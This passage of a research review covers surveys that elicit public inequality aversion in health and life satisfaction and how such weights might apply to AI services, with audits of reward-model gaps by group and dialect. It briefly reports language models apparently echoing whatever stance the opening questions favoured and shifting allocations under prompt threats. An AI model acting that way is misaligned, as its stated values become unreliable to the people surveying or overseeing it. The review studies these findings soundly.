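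Some of the mixed results show people agreeing with incompatible principles. In a NICE panel of 26 members of the public, 60% wanted to concentrate resources on the most disadvantaged, but 83% agreed that resources should go where they would have the greatest impact on the whole population. In a postal survey in Leicester, 8% thought that a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 should be treated before a rich person with a life expectancy of 85, and the other 92% wanted equal treatment. People may support a programme that favours a disadvantaged group without wanting a doctor to put a poor patient ahead of a rich one.

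McNamara and colleagues also found limited evidence that people mind gaps in length of life more than equally large gaps in quality of life. This is a reason for caution about applying the results to a language model, because better answers usually make a life a little easier rather than longer, and so resemble the health gains for which the evidence of aversion is weakest.

### What the discarded answers imply

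Researchers who run benefit trade-off surveys discard many of the answers they collect, usually because the respondent switched back and forth between programmes or switched from A to B as B got worse. Shimamoto and colleagues discarded 54% of completed surveys, the Dutch researchers 57%, and Slejko and colleagues 37%. For the English survey, Slejko and colleagues report that 47% were discarded, while Boujaoude and colleagues report 53%.

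The Australian researchers excluded only 22% of respondents, but they had already screened out 2,435 of the 5,540 people who started. They used answers from about 44% of everyone who started. Early screening makes a survey look cleaner, but it doesn't show what the excluded people think.

Slejko and colleagues couldn't classify the answers of 774 people. Even if none of those people was averse to inequality, the 1,140 or so who clearly were would still make up 55% of those who completed the survey. The same pessimistic assumption gives 69% in the Australian survey. The conclusion that most people who can complete such a survey would trade some total health for equality is therefore fairly secure in these two surveys. The English, Dutch and smaller American surveys discarded too many answers to support it on their own.

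The size of the weight is much less certain. The median for everyone who completed Slejko and colleagues' survey could fall anywhere between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the usable answers, depending on what the 774 people without usable answers wanted. A quarter of the usable answers gave an ε of 5.97 or less, and at least a quarter were maximin or egalitarian, so the median ε could be below 6 or infinite.

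Careless answers can also pass the filter. A person who clicks A seven times counts as pro-rich, and one who clicks B seven times counts as an egalitarian. In the Dutch survey, people who did badly on the quality checks gave these answers much more often than people who did well:

- Always A: 18.3% against 1.1%.
- Always B: 19.8% against 4.9%.

In Shimamoto and colleagues' survey, 132 of the 440 usable respondents always chose A and 154 always chose B. Excluding all 286 doesn't change the median answer, because the two groups are nearly the same size, but it raises the share averse to inequality from 66% to 88%, the same share as in the other American survey. Much of the apparent polarisation could therefore come from people who didn't engage with the questions, although some of the 286 surely meant what they chose.

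The median ε is less stable when Shimamoto and colleagues restrict the sample to people who took longer. It falls from 9.1 to about 6.2 among those who spent at least ten minutes on the survey beyond the three-minute video, and to about 4.5 among those who spent at least fifteen. The last figure gives a weight of 2.6, the same as in the Netherlands. Only 104 people took that long, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a weight of seven may be too high for people who think longer about the choice.

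In the Netherlands, older, poorer and less educated participants were also more likely to be excluded for failing the checks. The researchers corrected for age, sex and education but not for income, and they could not correct for differences in opinion that these characteristics don't predict. Poorer people, who would benefit most from the weights, therefore had less influence on the estimate.

Better instructions can reduce the losses. Boujaoude and colleagues asked people with inconsistent answers to reconsider them, and the median did not change when the corrected answers were included. Researchers can also keep the inconsistent answers and estimate how much error they contain. This was done in the earlier British experiment on income weights, where participants used sliders to divide a fixed budget between groups. According to Slejko and colleagues, that experiment's weights on the poorest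 fifth were slightly lower than those in their own study, though differences in method make an exact comparison difficult.

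## Why the elicited number changes with the question, the scale and the respondent

English respondents to the benefit trade-off had a median inequality aversion exponent of 10.95. Another study, which asked a British sample about life satisfaction instead of health and used a different method, got 0.48. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because the same exponent implies very different weights on each. The form of the question, the size of the starting gap and the people answering also affect the result.

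### Rating a gain or choosing a gamble

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 UK adults about life satisfaction on the usual 0 to 10 scale. They told respondents to treat raising someone from 2 to 3 as worth 100 units. Respondents then rated seven other one-point rises on sliders from 0 to 100.

| Rise in life satisfaction | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
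|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

A one-point gain for someone at 9 was therefore worth about half as much as for someone at 2. An Atkinson curve with an exponent of 0.48 fits this, since (9/2)^0.48 is about 2. But if the two levels are 62 and 74 healthy years, the same exponent makes a gain at 62 count only 1.09 times as much as a gain at 74. Conversely, an exponent of 10.95 would make a gain at a life satisfaction of 2 count about 14 million times as much as a gain at 9, and neither set of respondents endorsed anything like that.

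*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale but reports much stronger inequality aversion. Its 300 UK participants rated five fictional lives, from someone with a job they love and close friends to someone too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Acting as policymakers, participants also chose between two policies. One gave everyone the middle of three lives, and the other gave some people the better life and some the worse. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and as low as 1 in a million if needed, until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

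When none of the outcomes was death, the median participant refused a gamble with a 1 in 5 chance of loss and accepted one with a 1 in 10 chance. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the median participant would be indifferent at about 14%, which means a loss counts about 6 times as much as the corresponding gain (0.86/0.14). When participants gambled with their own lives instead, the median ratio was 2.2.

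Layard and Oparina compare the two studies by setting the value of a rise from 2 to 4 at 100. A rise from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles, depending on how the analyst combines the participants' answers. The lowest figure uses a ratio of 4, the median when each participant's answers are averaged. Each two-point step is then worth a quarter of the step below it, so the value falls from 100 to 1.6 after three steps. An Atkinson curve would need an ε of roughly 1.8 to 3.5 to match the range from the gambles.

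Someone who refuses the unequal policy may dislike inequality, or may dislike gambling with other people's lives. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are. Cooper and colleagues tested how much this tendency matters by calculating the equally distributed equivalent of life satisfaction in the UK, where the average is 7.45. The median participant's policy choices implied an equivalent of 5.69, a sacrifice of 1.76 points for equality. After a standard correction for small probabilities, the sacrifice was at most 0.74 points in all four of their calculations. The correction is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments that tested no probability below 1%.

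Studies of income show a similar pattern. According to Layard and Oparina, people who judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one usually give an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, while people who choose between whole societies give values from 1 to over 3. Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, used both a direct trade-off and a lottery in England. The lottery, in which respondents chose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's position in it, produced higher values. Average estimates ran from about 0.8 to 1.5, but the paper's abstract gives that range for health and its introduction for income, so it is unclear which kind of inequality people minded more.

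The question format affects the answer even when every question is about health. In *Aversion to Health Inequality*, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023) had 337 UK participants use sliders to divide a budget among three hypothetical people, some of whom gained more health than others from the same resources. No participant maximised total health. The median participant's ε was 3.2, which makes a gain to someone with 62 healthy years count 1.8 times as much as the same gain to someone with 74. The English benefit trade-off gave a weight of 6.9. The result also depends on whether the analyst reports a median or a pooled estimate, since fitting a single ε to everyone's choices together gave 1.4 and a weight of 1.3.

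### Who answers, and whether they understand

In Layard and Oparina's survey, 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense at all. Their ε was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among people who found the questions completely clear. Confused respondents tended to give every rise the same rating, which counts as no concern for inequality under the formula. The overall ε of 0.48 may therefore be too low.

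Confusion can have the opposite effect in a benefit trade-off, where a respondent who clicks the more equal programme every time looks extremely egalitarian. Robson and colleagues found this pattern far more often among Dutch participants who did badly on the quality checks. Removing careless answers is sensible in both formats, but whether it raises or lowers the estimate depends on which careless answer is easiest to give.

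People still care about inequality after being taught about the trade-off. Costa-Font and Cowell describe an experiment that tested two online lessons: a video with opposing points of view and a spreadsheet that showed respondents what their answers implied. Afterwards, a small health gain to the poorest fifth still counted 2.6 and 7.0 times as much as a gain to the richest.

Measured inequality aversion also varies with respondents' life satisfaction, age and sex. In Layard and Oparina's survey, ε was 0.57 among people who rated their own life satisfaction at 3 or 4, but 0.14 among those who rated it at 10. It was 0.55 for people under 35 and 0.36 for people aged 55 and over. Men were more averse to inequality than women, but the opposite was true in the Dutch health survey when the groups had income labels, so demographic patterns in one survey are a poor guide to another.

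In the same Dutch survey, Robson and colleagues found that people who felt closer to the worse-off group gave it more priority, but only among those whom a separate question had classified as selfish rather than altruistic. An AI developer that surveyed only its most satisfied users might therefore get a lower weight than one that surveyed the people its model serves badly.

### The same lives on three scales

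A level-dependent weight also changes with the measure of health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Skarda, Lomas and Cookson, 2026) calculated three kinds of healthy life expectancy from the same English data.

| Measure | Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | Weight at ε = 1 | Weight at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
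| Quality-adjusted years | 66.4 | 77.6 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Years without disability | 53.4 | 69.4 | 1.30 | 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 51.4 | 70.0 | 1.36 | 21.69 |

The two lower rows use yes-or-no scales, which count a year with a disability, or in less than good health, as 0, as if the person were dead. The quality-adjusted measure gives that year partial credit. Deprived people spend more of their lives in poor health, so counting those years as 0 widens the gap, and a high exponent magnifies the difference. To make the measures more comparable, Skarda and colleagues suggest replacing 1 and 0 with the average quality of life of people in each state, with a further deduction for the heavier burden of illness in deprived groups.

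A developer who scores answers as right or wrong would face the same problem. Suppose an assistant completes 90% of tasks correctly for one group and 60% for another. At ε = 10, a gain to the second group counts 58 times as much as a gain to the first. If a wrong answer is half as useful as a correct one, the groups' average scores become 0.95 and 0.80, and the weight falls to 5.6. The developer has to decide how useful a wrong answer is before using any ε.

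### A smaller or larger starting gap

The Atkinson formula assumes that a person's ε stays the same whatever the size of the gap. Horn, Norheim and Barra tested this in *Inequality Aversion in Health* (2025) by giving Norwegian respondents two sets of benefit trade-off tasks with different starting levels of inequality. They kept 946 responses.

If either the Atkinson formula or Kolm's described these people's views, each person's parameter for that formula (ε in Atkinson's) should have been similar in both sets. Horn and colleagues found no convincing agreement for either, so the pooled median of 3.52 summarises answers that neither formula explains well.

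The public's answers about today's gap between groups don't reliably show what people would want after the gap has halved. This weakens the case for calculating a weight once and letting a formula adjust it during training. A developer could instead ask about several gap sizes and use the answers for each.

### Responsibility for the disadvantage

Researchers also used the sliders to study whether people give less priority to a disadvantage they regard as someone's own fault. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Welfare Weights for Health*, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2024) had 569 UK participants divide resources among hypothetical people, some of whom were described by income or smoking. Participants also rated how responsible people are for their income and for smoking on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median ratings were 6 for income and 10 for smoking.

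About 70% of the participants who saw smoking labels gave significantly more health to non-smokers, even though smokers are less healthy on average. Overall, a small gain to a non-smoker counted about 1.6 times as much as an equal gain to a smoker. Here a fixed weight against smokers as a group outweighed the extra weight they received for their lower level of health.

The balance depended on how responsible participants thought people are for smoking. In the fitted model, participants who see smoking as mostly outside a person's control give smokers priority overall, while those who rate responsibility above about 6 give priority to non-smokers. Participants who hold smokers entirely responsible count a non-smoker's gain nearly twice as much as a smoker's. The estimate for no responsibility is uncertain because very few participants held that view.

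Participants who held people more responsible for their incomes gave less priority to the poor, but this effect was not statistically significant in the fitted model. Even when people were held fully responsible for their incomes, the poor kept some priority because they were less healthy.

These results compare people who already held different beliefs, so they don't prove that changing someone's beliefs would change the weights. In the 2023 slider experiment, the researchers varied what participants knew by telling them how much of the difference in people's health gains from resources was caused by income. On average, this did not change the allocations. But whether low income causes poor health is a different question from whether people are to blame for low income.

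The cause of the gap could matter in the same way for an AI service. Respondents might give high priority to users who get worse answers because they write in a second language, and less to users who get them because they don't bother to explain what they want. If a survey described both groups as "users who get worse answers", respondents would have to guess the cause.

### Language models as respondents

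Asking a language model for the weight would be much cheaper than surveying thousands of people. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with very few questions. It assumes that the model ranks outcomes by a power mean of the groups' losses, with exponent p. At p = 1 only the weighted total of the losses matters, and as p rises the group with the largest loss counts for more.

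Each question offers two outcomes chosen so that one ranks higher at low values of p and the other at high values. The answer rules out part of the range, and the next question divides what is left. The method needed about ten questions on average and never more than 25. Becquey and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which are all well behind today's best models.

The result depended on where the search started. In a disaster relief scenario, all four models ended close to p = 1 when the search began there. When it began at the opposite extreme, they tended to give more priority to the worst off. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models may have been agreeing with whatever position the opening questions seemed to favour. A search that keeps narrowing the range produces a precise value even if the answers are inconsistent, so a precise value is not evidence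 that a model has a stable view.

Surveys of people could have the same weakness. The Dutch benefit trade-off always started with the largest gain for the worse-off group and worked down, and Cooper and colleagues always started their gambles at even odds. Starting some respondents at the other end would show whether the starting point changes their answers.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested models' behaviour instead of their stated views. Each of 20 models assigned a series of maths and general knowledge questions to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each smaller model received, and efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost. The overall score was the product of the two.

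| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Recipients with the best record so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour efficiency over equality. The models distributed tasks less equally than random choice did, but none scored above 70 for efficiency, far below the score of the simple rule that follows past performance. Fifteen of the 20 did worse overall than random choice. Much of this could be due to poor allocation rather than a preference for efficiency, especially since the models saw only the three most recent rounds.

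The benchmark doesn't produce an equity weight either. It treats each assigned task as a benefit to the recipient, like a job offer, but a small language model gains nothing from being given a maths problem. Threats and temptations in the prompt also moved the models towards more equal allocations, which is another reason not to treat their choices as settled values. A developer could still use language models to spot confusing wording in a draft questionnaire, but not to learn what the public would accept.

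### What carries over to AI services

The table applies the estimates to a health gap and to the assistant that completes 60% of tasks correctly for one group and 90% for another.

| Source of the estimate | ε | Weight at 62 and 74 healthy years | Weight at 60% and 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gains in life satisfaction, UK | 0.48 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Health sliders, UK, pooled | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
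| Gambles over life satisfaction, UK | about 1.8–3.5 | 1.4–1.9 | 2.1–4.1 |
| Health sliders, UK, median | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Benefit trade-off, Netherlands | 5.36 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Benefit trade-off, England | 10.95 | 6.9 | 85 |

A developer could cite published research for any weight from 1.2 to 85. But the published values of ε don't apply to AI services, because none of the respondents agreed to any of these weights for that use, and many might consider a correctly completed form less important than a year of healthy life.

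A developer can use the same method by offering people the same kind of trade-off, with measured levels of service in place of healthy years. Running it in two rounds, as in the Netherlands, would separate concern about the gap from a wish to favour a particular group.

### A survey about completed tasks

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 comparable tasks, such as explaining a tax letter or filling in a benefits form. It completes 80 correctly for native speakers and 60 for people writing in a second language. These figures are invented, but a real survey should use measured ones. Respondents learn that the two groups are equally large and choose between two updates:

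- Update A adds 6 correct tasks for the better-served group and 2 for the worse-served group.
- Update B adds 2 for the better-served group and between 7 and 1 for the worse-served group.

| Extra tasks for the worse-served group under B | Both groups' extra tasks under B (A gives 8) | Weight if the respondent is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
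| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | none |
| 1 | 3 | none |

The better-served group always gets 4 fewer tasks under B than under A. If B adds x tasks for the other group, that group gets x − 2 more than under A, so the weight at indifference is 4/(x − 2). This gives a weight for this particular gap without using the Atkinson or Kolm formula.

The developer should then repeat the choices with a smaller gap, say 80 and 75. Under the Atkinson formula, someone who switched from B to A between 4 and 3 extra tasks at the larger gap should now switch between 6 and 5. Someone who gives second-language users a fixed weight would still switch between 4 and 3. Given the Norwegian results, many people may fit neither pattern.

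The first round would not name the groups. A later round would name them and randomly vary the explanation for the gap. Some respondents would read that the assistant misunderstands second-language phrasing, and others would read that one group gives it too little information. Random assignment would show whether responsibility for the gap changes the weights, which the smoking study could not show.

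Respondents would need to pass a comprehension check, such as reading from a chart how many tasks Update B adds for each group. It is better to let everyone finish and exclude people afterwards, as in the Dutch survey, so that the developer can see how the exclusions change the result. In that survey, the share of respondents whose answers fitted a recognised pattern rose from 26% in the lowest quality tier to 68% in the middle tier and 86% in the highest. At the Dutch rate of exclusion, 1,000 usable answers would require about 2,300 participants. The developer should also ask whether respondents belong to the worse-served group and report their answers separately.

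In a second question format, respondents could rate gains directly, as in the life satisfaction survey. An increase from 40 to 50 correct tasks would be fixed at 100 units, and respondents would rate each further increase of 10 against it. The slider should go above 100, because Layard and Oparina's respondents could not rate a gain higher up the scale as more important than the fixed one. Half the respondents would start with the ratings and half with the choices, and the choices would also be presented in both ascending and descending order.

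The two formats will probably give different weights, and the developer should publish both. If the weights are 2 and 4, using either as a fixed group weight selects Y from the fictional policies X, Y and Z, so the difference doesn't affect the decision. If they are 1.3 and 4, the first selects X and the second selects Y, and the developer has to choose between them and explain the choice.

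## Measurements of which groups existing reward models serve worse

To use any elicited weight, a developer has to know which groups are worse off and by how much. Researchers have measured several gaps between groups in publicly downloadable reward models, most of them a few percentage points. None of these measurements shows how much each group benefits.

### Agreement with nine kinds of group

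The broadest audit is *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2025). They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, scored competing responses and answered questions about themselves. They turned each person's scores into pairwise choices and counted how often a reward model ranked the two responses as that person did. They tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. For an attribute such as religion, they measured the gap as the highest agreement rate of any group minus the lowest.

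| Attribute | Range of gaps across the nine models (points) | Median gap | Models with a significant difference | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 10.1 | 8 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 7.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 6.0 | 9 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 5.8 | 8 | 43 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 4.4 | 8 | 95 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 2 | 3 |
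| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 20 |

The two widest gaps are also the least reliable. The five people with basic English supplied 93 interactions, and the three Sikh participants supplied 52. Even if every interaction were an independent comparison, an agreement rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points for the basic English group and 7 points for the Sikh group. The gap between the highest and lowest groups also tends to grow with the number of groups. With equal sampling error and no real differences, it would be about 1.8 times as wide for ten religions as for three genders.

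The differences by location and age have better support, because the groups are larger and eight of the nine models show them. But the significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat comparisons as independent even though each participant supplied an average of about 19 interactions.

This audit comes closest to measuring the second meaning of "worse off", being badly served by the model. But it tests only how well the reward model predicts a group's choices, and a group whose members choose inconsistently will have low agreement with any model.

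Training data seems to matter. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b start from the same language model but were trained on different preference datasets, and their gaps for religion are 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but the largest model they tested had the widest gap for religion.

### Opinions written in a group's name

In a second test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to imagine being a member of each group and answer controversial questions, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, in at most 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers. This test is about minority preferences, since it measures whether the reward model favours some groups' opinions over others'.

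Answers in the name of non-religious people scored −6.33 on average, higher than those for any religion, while Buddhist answers scored −7.23. The average was −5.08 for native English speakers, −4.84 for advanced speakers and −5.38 for people with basic English. The averages followed no clear order by education: people who had completed secondary school had the highest, people with vocational training had the lowest, and graduates were in between.

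These results are weak evidence about real people, because GPT-4o invented the opinions. Answers for someone located in Asia scored slightly higher than answers for someone in Europe, but answers for someone of Asian ethnicity scored below those for most other ethnicities. The researchers also scored real public statements from seven countries and again found differences by country. Canada scored second lowest, although the invented answers for people in Northern America outside the United States had scored near the top.

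Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps by fine-tuning two reward models to give equal scores to answers written in different groups' names, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The average agreement gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. But both models scored 3 to 11 points lower on every kind of standard test (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning).

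The method can level down, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would meet the equal-scores goal perfectly and be useless. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups that the models had matched poorly and fell slightly for some others. The published results give only the average gap, not each group's level, so a developer can't calculate from them whether an equally distributed equivalent rose. Narrowing the gap doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a controlled setting, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that learning separate rewards for different kinds of preference cut the gap from 15.9 to 9.6 points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%.

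### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when different groups supply the ratings, which an audit of finished reward models can't show. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

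The groups rated responses from the same pool differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.

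The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour. It does not show which users lose from the change, or that Black or conservative participants' ratings make models worse, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every model and nobody asked the participants which of the trained models they preferred. The experiment therefore concerns the third meaning of "worse off", holding minority preferences.

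Technical choices often mattered more than the choice of raters. The table gives the fall in toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| How the developer uses the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Keep every rating, two-point scale without neutral answers | 0.198 |
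| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Replacing the majority rating with all the ratings lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the effect may come from having more data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so the unanimous dataset contains only around 260 of the 1,761. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both leave one label per response.

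The training algorithm also mattered. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another algorithm, GRPO, by 0.020. A developer who changed the raters and the pipeline together could easily mistake an effect of the pipeline for a difference between groups.

### Dialect

A dialect study can change a text's wording while keeping its meaning fixed, which separates poor service from different preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, into African American English, then tested whether 17 open reward models still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell in all 17, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. When a prompt requested a partner's iPhone PIN in standard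 English, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN, but the translation reversed that ranking.

This is evidence that reward models serve speakers of the dialect badly, but the "better" responses come from the original dataset, and these speakers did not choose them.

A second comparison tested whether the models favour standard English itself, and the results were mixed. All 17 models scored the standard version of the machine-translated responses higher. With 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain part of the apparent bias. But the human-written texts had no prompts, so the two tests aren't fully comparable.

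Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on about 1,200 reasoning problems. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the problem in standard English and once after the problem in African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the topic. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithms and with African American English for logic and planning.

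These results are compatible with the earlier accuracy gap because the two studies measured different things. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so giving every answer to a dialect question a slightly lower score does no harm by itself. Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models rank worse answers above better ones, which does cause harm. None of these studies ran that test on the ten newer models.

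Yang also tested how well language models answer. In nine small open models, writing the problem in African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors or translation into another language lowered it by at most 1.2. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 mini also did worse on problems in the dialect. They are the newest models in any of these studies, but both are behind today's leading models.

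Equity weights in the reward may not be enough to close this gap, because base models, which have had no training on human preferences, already predicted the dialect less well. Splitting the text into single characters, to test whether the way models normally divide words caused the accuracy gap, didn't consistently narrow it.

Four reward models appear in both the dialect study by Mire and colleagues and the audit by Li and colleagues, but they rank differently in the two, so a developer's choice of the fairest model would depend on the measure. In the audit, RM-Mistral-7B had wider gaps than Eurus-RM-7b for religion, ethnicity, location and English proficiency. But in the dialect study, its accuracy fell by only 2 points on African American English, which was not significant, while Eurus-RM-7b's fell by 4.

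### Why these gaps can't yet set a weight

The Atkinson formula needs a level of benefit for each group on a scale with a true zero. Accuracy isn't such a scale here, because random guessing would be right half the time. In the dialect study, one reward model was right 82% of the time on standard English and 75% on African American English. At an inequality aversion of 10.95, the median in the English health survey, those figures would give dialect speakers a weight of 2.7 relative to standard English speakers. If 50% counts as zero, the levels become 32 and 25 and the weight rises to 15.

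The users' own ratings in PRISM may be a poor substitute for a measure of benefit. Black and African participants rated responses 70.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.7 for White participants. Participants with basic English averaged 67.1, compared with 64.9 for native speakers. If a developer treated these ratings as levels of benefit, an inequality aversion of 10.95 would make a gain to a White participant count 2.5 times as much as an equal gain to a Black participant.

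The Black participants in PRISM may really have received more helpful answers, since people wrote their own prompts. But Black participants also gave higher ratings in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, where everyone rated responses from the same pool, which suggests that at least part of the difference comes from how people rate. A developer would need everyone to rate some of the same answers before using the ratings to compare groups.

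The measurements also provide little information about disadvantage in life, the first meaning of "worse off". The nine attributes in the audit by Li and colleagues include education and employment but not income or health. Yang offers one loose link to income, through tokens, the short chunks in which language models process text. The same text usually takes more tokens in African American, Appalachian or Chicano English than in standard English, but fewer in Indian or Singaporean English. Longer inputs can cost more and take longer to process. Yang notes that the ordering by token count roughly follows the groups' average incomes in the United States, but these averages don't show whether a particular user is poor.

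When groups overlap, it is easy to count one disadvantage several times. PRISM has 117 Black or African participants and 114 participants in Africa, and presumably many are in both groups. Li and colleagues examined one attribute at a time, so a single difference could appear under ethnicity, location and religion. A developer who multiplied together a weight for each attribute would give the same people far more priority than intended. Ali and colleagues reduced this problem in their analysis of the ratings by estimating the effects of several attributes together, but their fine-tuning experiments also varied one attribute at a time.

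Group averages can hide the people a model serves worst. Suppose a reward model agrees with every member of one group 65% of the time. In another group, it agrees with three quarters of the members 75% of the time and with the rest 35% of the time. Both groups average 65%. Even if agreement measured benefit properly, the second group's equally distributed equivalent would be only 40% at an inequality aversion of 10.95. Such variation is likely, because members of one group often disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity ratings within each group they compared was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

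A usable baseline would record how often an assistant succeeds at comparable tasks for each person and how well off that person is in other respects, such as income, health, schooling and language. It would need several tasks per person to find the badly served members of each group. It would also need many more people from the groups that are now almost absent. PRISM, for example, has five participants with basic English and 40 with intermediate English. If each person did one task, a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 75%.

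## Experiments that train models with egalitarian or weighted objectives

Researchers began training language models with welfare formulas in 2022, without a good measure of who is worse off. They used ratings, survey answers or simulated preferences to measure benefit. Their experiments can show whether changing the formula changes the model, but not whether disadvantaged users gain.

### Choosing between drafts

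*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a model meant to write statements that people with different views could accept. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 statements from each group's opinions. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, a power mean combined each draft's predictions into a score, and the group received the draft with the highest score.

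In 41% of the rounds where a group disagreed about the original question, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

However, the choice of power mean made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues selected drafts by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted agreement, then asked the groups to rate them. None of the three methods produced the drafts that scored highest on its own measure. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, drafts selected by the minimum had lower minimum agreement than drafts selected by the average.

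Bakker and colleagues suggest that averaging ratings already favours drafts that win over dissenters. The formulas select different drafts only if there is a trade-off between group members' ratings. For example, ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3 have a higher average than five ratings of 5, but a lower minimum. If the 16 drafts differ mainly in how well they are written, every formula selects the same one. In about half the rounds, the whole group started on the same side of the question, so there was little conflict to resolve.

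Prediction error may also have contributed, because the minimum depends on a single prediction, while the average evens out errors across the group. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted minimum can therefore mean choosing the one with the largest prediction error for its least satisfied reader.

### Training for the lowest group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put the minimum into the training itself. Their algorithm has two stages.

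1. Start with one reward model for each group that the developer expects to find. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, refit each model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. At each training step, estimate the average reward that each group gets from the current language model. Find the group with the lowest average and update the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

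Annotators don't need to report their group, but the developer must choose how many groups there are. The second stage also compares rewards across separately fitted models, so the arbitrary constants in those models can determine which group counts as having the lowest reward.

The case for separate rewards is strong. In an experiment with users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42%, worse than chance, for the minority.

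Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, for three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original model, with GPT-4 judging on behalf of each group.

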